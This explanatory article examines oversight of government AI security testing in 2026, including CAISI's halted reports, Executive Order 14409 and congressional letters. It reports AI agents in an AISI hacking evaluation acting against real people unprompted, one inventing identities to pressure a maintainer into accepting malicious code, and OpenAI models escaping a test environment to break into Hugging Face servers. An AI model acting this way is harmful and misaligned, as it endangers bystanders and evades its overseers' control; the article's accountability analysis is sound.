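# Oversight of government security testing of AI: inspectors general, notification of Congress and public reporting

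## What oversight of government AI testing means

Oversight of government AI testing means checking the work of public agencies that test privately developed artificial intelligence for dangerous capabilities. Several governments test frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable of their time, often before the developer releases them. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The agencies keep much of what they find secret because they have confidential access to a company's product, and because a full account of results on subjects such as computer hacking and biological weapons could help an attacker. Oversight depends on whether people outside the testing team can still learn what the team did, judge whether it did the work properly, and act if it did not.

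### How a test works

Testing an AI model requires access to it, which in the United States depends on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions lack some of the filters and trained refusals that stop an ordinary customer from getting help with an attack. Testers use them to learn the most the model can do, since a determined user may get around the safeguards.

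At other times the testers attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total doing this to its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. Testing safeguards is different from testing capabilities, because a model's safeguards may be strong or weak whatever its capabilities.

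Next the testers set tasks. For hacking, they often use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the usual exercise, in which an AI agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. For biology, they test whether the model gives a person real help towards making something dangerous. Testers repeat tasks because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Each run produces a transcript, a full record of the prompts, the model's outputs, its calls to software tools and the results. The testers search the transcripts with software, read some by hand, and summarise their findings as a score or a judgement.

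The developer may then use the finding to fix the product. Specialists from other parts of government see some of the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. When CAISI tests an unreleased model, the public may learn only that the number of completed evaluations has increased.

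The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The center shares government AI testing in the United States with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. AISI tests AI for the British government. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have founded their own institutes.

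### Checking the company and checking the tester

"Oversight" of AI testing can mean the government's scrutiny of companies or someone else's scrutiny of the government. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, uses the first meaning when it says the executive order aims to expand "voluntary national security oversight" of advanced models. The two kinds of oversight are largely independent. A law could require every developer to submit every model to a secret agency that answered to nobody, and a government could also run an open, well-audited testing office whose findings companies were free to ignore.

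The debate over CAISI's budget shows how easily testing AI companies is confused with overseeing that testing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte argued at a House science committee hearing in July 2026 that the unit needs close to $100 million a year. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and his bill, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million. More money would buy more tests of companies, and probably better ones, but it would not by itself let outsiders see the results.

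Outsiders can check older kinds of safety testing more easily than they can check AI testing. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke compares AI testing with the work of the federal road-safety agency, which runs cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, draws a similar comparison with drug approvals and environmental permits in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Hickok points out that agencies in those fields work with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine.

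The comparison with crash testing is limited, partly because, as Hickok concedes, a secret hacking benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing crash-test data carries no such danger. Some secrecy in AI testing is therefore justified, and the practical problem is deciding who should review the tests on the public's behalf.

The company being tested can provide a little of this oversight. It knows its own model and has every reason to protest a careless finding, but not one that is too favorable.

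### How a test can fail without anyone noticing

Suppose a developer gives a government agency a new model, Heron, three weeks before release. The agency has one simulated network and time to let Heron try to break into it three times. All three attempts fail, and the agency reports that Heron poses little risk. In fact, Heron can break into the network one time in five. A model with that success rate will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), but twenty times in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. The testers' conclusion was wrong even though they were honest. A reader could quickly spot the problem from the number of attempts, but not from the conclusion alone.

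The story could go differently. The team makes twenty attempts, sees four successes and writes a warning, but an official who does not want trouble with the industry changes "can break into networks" to "shows some relevant skill", or withholds the warning. Or the official passes it on, and the government restricts Heron because its maker has quarrelled with the president, while a rival's model with the same score goes on sale. Or Heron, which has a live internet connection during the test, breaks into a real hospital's server and the agency keeps quiet about it. In most of these versions, the public sees the same line, which says that the government tested Heron.

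The evidence that government tests may be weak comes mostly from the design of the testing scheme. The Congressional Research Service warns that the executive order's voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order allows the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners. Nobody has publicly shown that a dangerous model passed the tests.

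The worry about softened findings also rests on the opportunity to change them, since nobody has produced an altered finding. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry, in the wording that ABC News carried. There is also an innocent explanation for the move. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a White House official's account of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some people expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both sides may well be right, because reporting to the White House gets a warning to the president faster but also exposes it to more people with political reasons to change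 it.

The nearest real parallel to the restriction of Heron is a June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter on 12 June. The letter required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models. It argued that the software vulnerabilities at issue were relatively simple and that other publicly available models could also find them without bypassing any safeguards. The company was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate it a supply-chain risk after a failed contract renegotiation.

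If Anthropic was right about that, the restriction looks hard to defend on security grounds alone. But officials worried that malicious users could get around the models' safeguards, a concern any government might share, and Commerce lifted the curbs on 30 June after the company promised to address the risks. The administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that it had not singled out one firm. To settle the question of motive, an outsider would need more than the public evidence, including the government's reasoning and its results for comparable models from other companies.

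Harm to bystanders is the risk that has come closest to happening. In late July 2026 AISI ran a routine hacking evaluation with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In a small share of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without being told to. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the behaviour went unnoticed for about three days, until general security monitoring picked up odd traffic. AISI has since begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

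AISI deserves credit for publishing all this itself, but it means the main account of AISI's failure is its own. Scientific American sought interviews for *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), but AISI declined and the British government did not make staff available.

### The people and tools that can check a tester

Most large US agencies have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency's work and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can often read files that no outsider could, though their legal powers vary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch from outside, on behalf of Congress.

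Congressional committees question officials, write the laws that set up agencies, and influence agency budgets. The House and Senate intelligence committees can also receive classified reports in closed session. But committees can act only on what they know. In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Administration officials had told it to stop about two months earlier, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026) reported at the time.

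Courts act only when somebody brings a case. A company hurt by a finding knows about it and can afford lawyers, but people put at risk by a lenient finding will probably never hear of the test. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request US agency records, with exemptions for classified material and some other information. A public report reaches people without a request, but the agency that wrote it chose what to include. An outside reviewer can examine the evidence behind the report. AISI intends to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review the July incident. The two were still working out the scope when AISI published, and any outside review is limited by its scope and access.

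Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 contains no role for the GAO, no requirement for unclassified summaries to Congress and no route for freedom-of-information requests. The text does omit all three, but that does not mean the order abolished the GAO's powers or the right to request records, which come from statutes. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". Classification is a larger obstacle, and it shuts out the public far more completely than it does an auditor with a security clearance.

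### Six questions for any arrangement

The same questions apply to an AI evaluation, a covert operation or a missile trial, so they can be used to compare systems of oversight.

1. Who decides what to test? Whoever chooses the models and the dangers to look for also chooses what will stay unexamined. Under the executive order developers decide whether to take part, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold.

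2. Who must learn the result, and when? A warning that arrives after release is of little use. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase with no deadline in it and no mention of Congress.

3. What records may a reviewer see? A two-page summary would have hidden Heron's three attempts. Transcripts would have shown them, and a comparison of the team's draft with the final version would have exposed the official's edits.

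4. What does the public get? The answer can range from a full report, through a yearly count of tests, to nothing. Even a bare count lets people notice when testing stops.

5. What follows if someone ignores the duty? An agency that misses a reporting deadline may lose money or face a court order, or it may face nothing worse than an annoyed letter from a committee chairman. The order's closing provisions state that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

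6. Who can dismiss the reviewer? A reviewer who owes the job to the official under review has a reason to go easy. CAISI's own leadership shows how quickly such a power can work: in April 2026 the White House asked a new director to resign within days of his arrival. He was a tester and not a reviewer, but an inspector whom the president can remove is open to the same pressure. The head of the GAO, by contrast, serves a fifteen-year term, and the president alone cannot end it.

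## CAISI: from published to unpublished evaluations

In late 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published two detailed reports, each on a new American model. It has not published a full report on an American model since, although it has tested dozens. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments altogether, and no known law prohibited such an order.

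### The first agreements and reports

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to the companies' new models before and after release but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not provide for public transparency. The institute still published joint reports with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

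The Claude report covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and in most cases they succeeded. The government published this finding even though it was awkward for the company. The testers had worked for a short period and called their results preliminary. The report came out about four weeks after the model, too late to help anyone decide whether to start using it.

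Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, and its public reports began to focus on China. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate, publish" the evaluations. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) later quoted this passage in a letter to Lutnick.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and tested their security and censorship. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which CAISI published that December, gives scores on CVE-Bench, a set of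 hacking tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 65.6 per cent.

Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 50.5 per cent on the same tasks. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Unlike the DeepSeek evaluation, the report has no results on jailbreaks or on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Both reports included American models only for comparison.

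### More than forty evaluations, a handful of reports

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). CAISI therefore had arrangements with five leading American developers. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities, but it did not list informing the public as a purpose.

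The same announcement gave a total of more than 40 completed evaluations. By then CAISI and its predecessor had published five full reports on particular models, and two more came out in July. The table leaves out guidance and research on testing methods.

| Report published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, United States |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, United States |
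| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China |

Five reports out of more than 40 evaluations is at most about one in eight. The share for American models is probably lower. NIST tied the count to evaluations under agreements with developers, and CAISI has announced no such agreement with a Chinese company. It can download most Chinese models, as it did with GLM-5.2. If the count excludes Chinese models, the public has seen two reports out of more than 40, or less than one in twenty. These shares are rough because NIST did not define an evaluation, and two rounds of tests on one model may count twice.

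The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, cited unnamed people who said White House officials ordered the removal while finishing the executive order on AI testing. Nobody has reported that the agreements themselves ended.

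### The instruction to stop

About a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The sources, again unnamed, said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

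Those sources described a dispute over who would have authority over testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security officials to have more say, and some of their colleagues resented it because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had argued for preserving CAISI's power, privately according to these accounts and publicly in a policy paper that month. The White House did not explain the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, that "the entire administration is working closely together", and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

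There is less evidence for the instruction than the number of later references to it suggests. No written order is known. Members of Congress who wrote about the halt cited the Journal's article, so their letters do not confirm it independently. However, Huston's statement contains no denial, and by November the Associated Press had also described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

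CAISI still published at least twice after June. It finished testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and nine days later released a full report and a summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or cleared the two assessments individually, or the instruction may have been looser than the Journal's sources believed. No official has said publicly which of these explanations is correct.

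CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how much an unclassified assessment can disclose. It names the benchmarks, gives the number of tasks in most of them, includes a margin of error for each score and describes how the testers ran the model. That is enough detail for a reader to catch a mistake like the one with Heron, the imaginary model whose testers stopped after three attempts. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests how well a model can build attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent.

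CAISI also contradicted Z.ai's claim that its model, GLM-5.2, ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also found a gap in the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks. PortBench and the safeguard tests are private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also means that outsiders cannot repeat them to check the scores.

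The Kimi K3 report, published six days later, gives less information about American models and covers only hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. The earlier report named the American models when giving such scores, but this one does not. The later report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of about 24 per cent on ExploitBench, where CAISI's own report had 21.4 per cent. A difference in set-up could easily explain the gap, but outsiders can ask about it only because both figures are public.

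By the time of the June instruction, CAISI had gone eighteen months without publishing a full report on an American model, apparently without anyone ordering it to stop. That changed what the public learns about American models more than the instruction did. The instruction threatened what CAISI still published, mainly reports on Chinese models that included scores for American ones.

### Why the halt broke no law

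CAISI publishes its evaluations by choice. According to Transformer, its duties, which include managing the voluntary agreements and testing foreign models, are "not currently codified" in statute. They come from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, so an administration can change them. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, submitted to a House hearing in January 2026, had already warned that AI evaluations "rely heavily on executive coordination" and urged Congress to give such work a durable basis in law.

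The documents that describe CAISI's work contain no firm duty to publish. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions none. The Action Plan comes closest, but its instruction to publish covers only censorship in Chinese models, and the words "as appropriate" leave the decision with the administration. The centre's current task list, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes no duty to publish results or report them to Congress. A private clause in one of the agreements could impose such a duty, but it would ordinarily be a promise to the company, which may be content for its results to stay secret.

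The task list also says that the centre leads *unclassified* evaluations. Much of its work may therefore be secret for reasons other than classification, such as a company's confidential information or an official's preference. Secrecy on those grounds can be justified, but it is easier to reverse than classification, and nobody needs a security clearance to examine the reasons for it.

Federal records law still requires agencies to preserve unpublished results, and people can obtain some of them through FOIA requests. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under FOIA for documents on the administration's wider voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release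 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The letters from Congress

Congress first objected in June, before the August questions that the Associated Press reported. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd supported the NSA's new role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

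The two August letters came from Democrats. On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials about the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked which agencies evaluate models and what part CAISI plays, whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking, and how the administration records the changes it asks companies to make. They did not ask about the publication halt. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

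Ten days later, Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports, removing the record of the testing agreements and, as he put it, ousting two directors. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The July reports support his complaint. The December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a censorship score in four languages, but the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include one.

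Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. No public answer to him or the senators is known, although officials may have replied privately. The letters are requests, and minority-party members normally cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Budd was in the majority, but he too wrote as a single senator, and his letter set no deadline.

The halt was reportedly meant to last while agencies carried out the executive order, but that reason has become less convincing. By early August the White House had met its deadline for the voluntary testing framework. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that it had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. In late November the newest assessment on the centre's main page was still the GLM-5.2 report from July, but that page is incomplete, since it omits the slightly later Kimi K3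 report.

### Directors and money

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days before the White House asked him to resign, a warning to every later director. Some unnamed officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. An agency can usually address legitimate concerns about a tester judging his former employer and its rivals by keeping him out of particular cases.

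Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in its opening paragraphs and as an ouster in its questions. The public evidence does not establish that anyone forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI. In August Khanna expected a nominee for the permanent post within several weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

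As acting head, Raman can run tests well, but he is in a weaker position to refuse an instruction from the White House or to insist on publishing something it dislikes, because he holds the post only until someone else is appointed. He also has a much larger institute to run. But he has that job to go back to, which may make him harder to intimidate than a director without one.

The centre's small budget gives it little influence of its own. NIST received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million went to the centre, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Transformer puts the centre's actual funds for the year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Britain's institute has about six to eight times as much, depending on the estimate.

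CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Its small size does not make it biased, but it does make it more dependent on the goodwill of others. CAISI needs companies to give it access to unreleased models, and one of those companies, OpenAI, has lobbied for CAISI's budget. A developer offended by a harsh public report could withhold its next model, and CAISI has no legal power to demand access.

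### Closer to the White House

CAISI was renamed after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026. The centre's duties changed little, and the change in who directs government AI policy matters more. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

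The November account of an informal reporting line to the White House relies on two unnamed former officials. The full article, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but no statute makes it independent. The centre is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The White House could always reach the testers through that chain. An informal line lets it bypass the secretary, and perhaps avoid leaving a document that an auditor or a committee could later request.

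The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up the force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objected that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

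It is reasonable to hope that moving CAISI closer to the president would give it more influence and money, because it appears to have had little influence from a distance. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical details when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet the results appear to have done little to shape the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over among themselves.

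But influence inside the government would not make the test results public. If CAISI did test the model, its unpublished results could help show whether the June restriction was justified. A centre that reported to the White House could publish as much as CAISI did in 2024 if officials wanted it to. Officials now decide case by case whether to publish, and the results would often let others judge those same officials' decisions.

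## Classified testing and access limits in 2026

Government agencies were secretly testing AI models well before the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The first known classified tests began in 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's warheads, started questioning Anthropic's Claude models to learn whether they would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The testers needed security clearances because they had to know secret design information to judge whether the models' answers were correct.

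The tests led to a new safeguard, a filter that Anthropic and the NNSA built to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early trials. It also said that year that it does not publish the test results, and that the NNSA gives it only high-level scores and guidance. A developer can normally protest against a careless finding, but Anthropic had little information with which to check the NNSA's findings.

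In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, President Biden tried to make this kind of testing routine. He directed the NSA to build a capacity for classified tests of hacking skills, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. CAISI was to run voluntary tests before release. CAISI and the Energy Department each had to report at least once a year, starting within 270 days. They had to summarise their findings, state whether a model needed fixing, and assess whether their own testing methods were good enough.

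These reports went to the president through the national security adviser. The testing provisions did not require sending them to Congress or releasing a public version. The first reports were due in July 2025, six months into President Trump's term, and none has become public. A president can drop these reporting requirements at any time because they come from a memorandum, not a statute.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

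Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not require even an internal report on testing. Section 3, which deals with testing, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified way of measuring how well a model can hack, and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models. The Defense Department acts through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

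The order first requires the agencies to develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process", which in practice means a set of hacking tests and a way of scoring them. It does not mention tests for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, so a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but hacked poorly would fall outside the scheme.

The agencies must then set the benchmark threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The public would not know the threshold, and Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that analysed the order for its clients, warns that developers may not know it in advance either.

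The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. On a strict reading, the determination is the choice of threshold, and a later clause leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. The usual reading is that the director also decides about individual models. NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director is not required to consult it on the determination.

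Participating developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, so the government may see it well before the public does. The order protects developers during this period with confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements.

Developers and the government also choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get a covered model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences. Under the order, they are meant to help protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models. It gives no criteria for choosing among candidates, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a business.

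The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or other advance permission for releasing a model. That sentence covers only section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

The order does not require anyone to inform Congress about the tests, and the words "Congress", "report" and "audit" do not appear in it. Its only instruction to share assessments is to share them with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". An agency could use that clause to show its results to independent researchers, but it doesn't have to. The order provides for publishing only its own text, at the Defense Department's expense. It gives no outside body a role in checking the benchmark, the threshold or the tests. The agencies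 still have duties under other statutes.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later, concerns the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies and increases the number of possible testers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. Agencies must also ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The Research Service notes that Congress may oversee the joint work, but its summary includes no duty to report the results to Congress.

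### An unclassified framework that stayed private

On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to read the framework. The official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

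The next day White House staff took companies through the document. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final version. They were therefore working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

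The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports from these sources that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not let others download them) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks" clearly, and one source paraphrased the government's definition as "you know what I mean". This fits poorly with the order, which ties coverage to a measured threshold.

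During the government's 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on access and detailed logs of who used them. The logs would help an investigator trace a leak, but the investigator could not see what the testers asked the model or how it answered unless the agencies also kept transcripts. Several officials would carry out the review, rather than a single office. That could bring in more expertise, but it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

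The final version also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. The omission stood out because in July, OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and no later release is known. Protect Democracy had requested it under FOIA on 7 August. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants only unclassified material: the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The group does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. The Office of the National Cyber Director has nevertheless withheld key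 documents.

The secrecy also affects developers that were not briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that they have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, relays a more serious concern that the government may be quietly deciding which firms get a head start. Nobody has shown that it has done so, and less advanced companies may have no model that qualifies. But a rejected company would find favouritism very hard to prove without seeing the criteria.

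### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence and coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

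No public document gives the force a role in testing models. The force could easily acquire one, because Clayton already coordinates the NSA and Memorandum 11 names him among the officials who may arrange joint tests with industry. CAISI's staff may be reporting to the force informally, but the Associated Press account of their new reporting line mentions only "an office of the White House".

The force's visible work so far concerns the companies. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the same body, met the six firms that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will monitor the safety of the companies'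 models, but the announced terms don't include checking the government's tests.

At the same meeting, the two sides repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers, pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House statement, as CNA reports it, gave this conclusion without the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how much work went into the assessment.

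### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration began trying to limit access to Anthropic's models before the executive order. In spring 2026 Anthropic shared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with 50 organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in their software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the White House objected when Anthropic proposed to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

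In June the administration went further and issued a legal order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and Protect Democracy alleges that it had ninety minutes to comply. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. The letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains.

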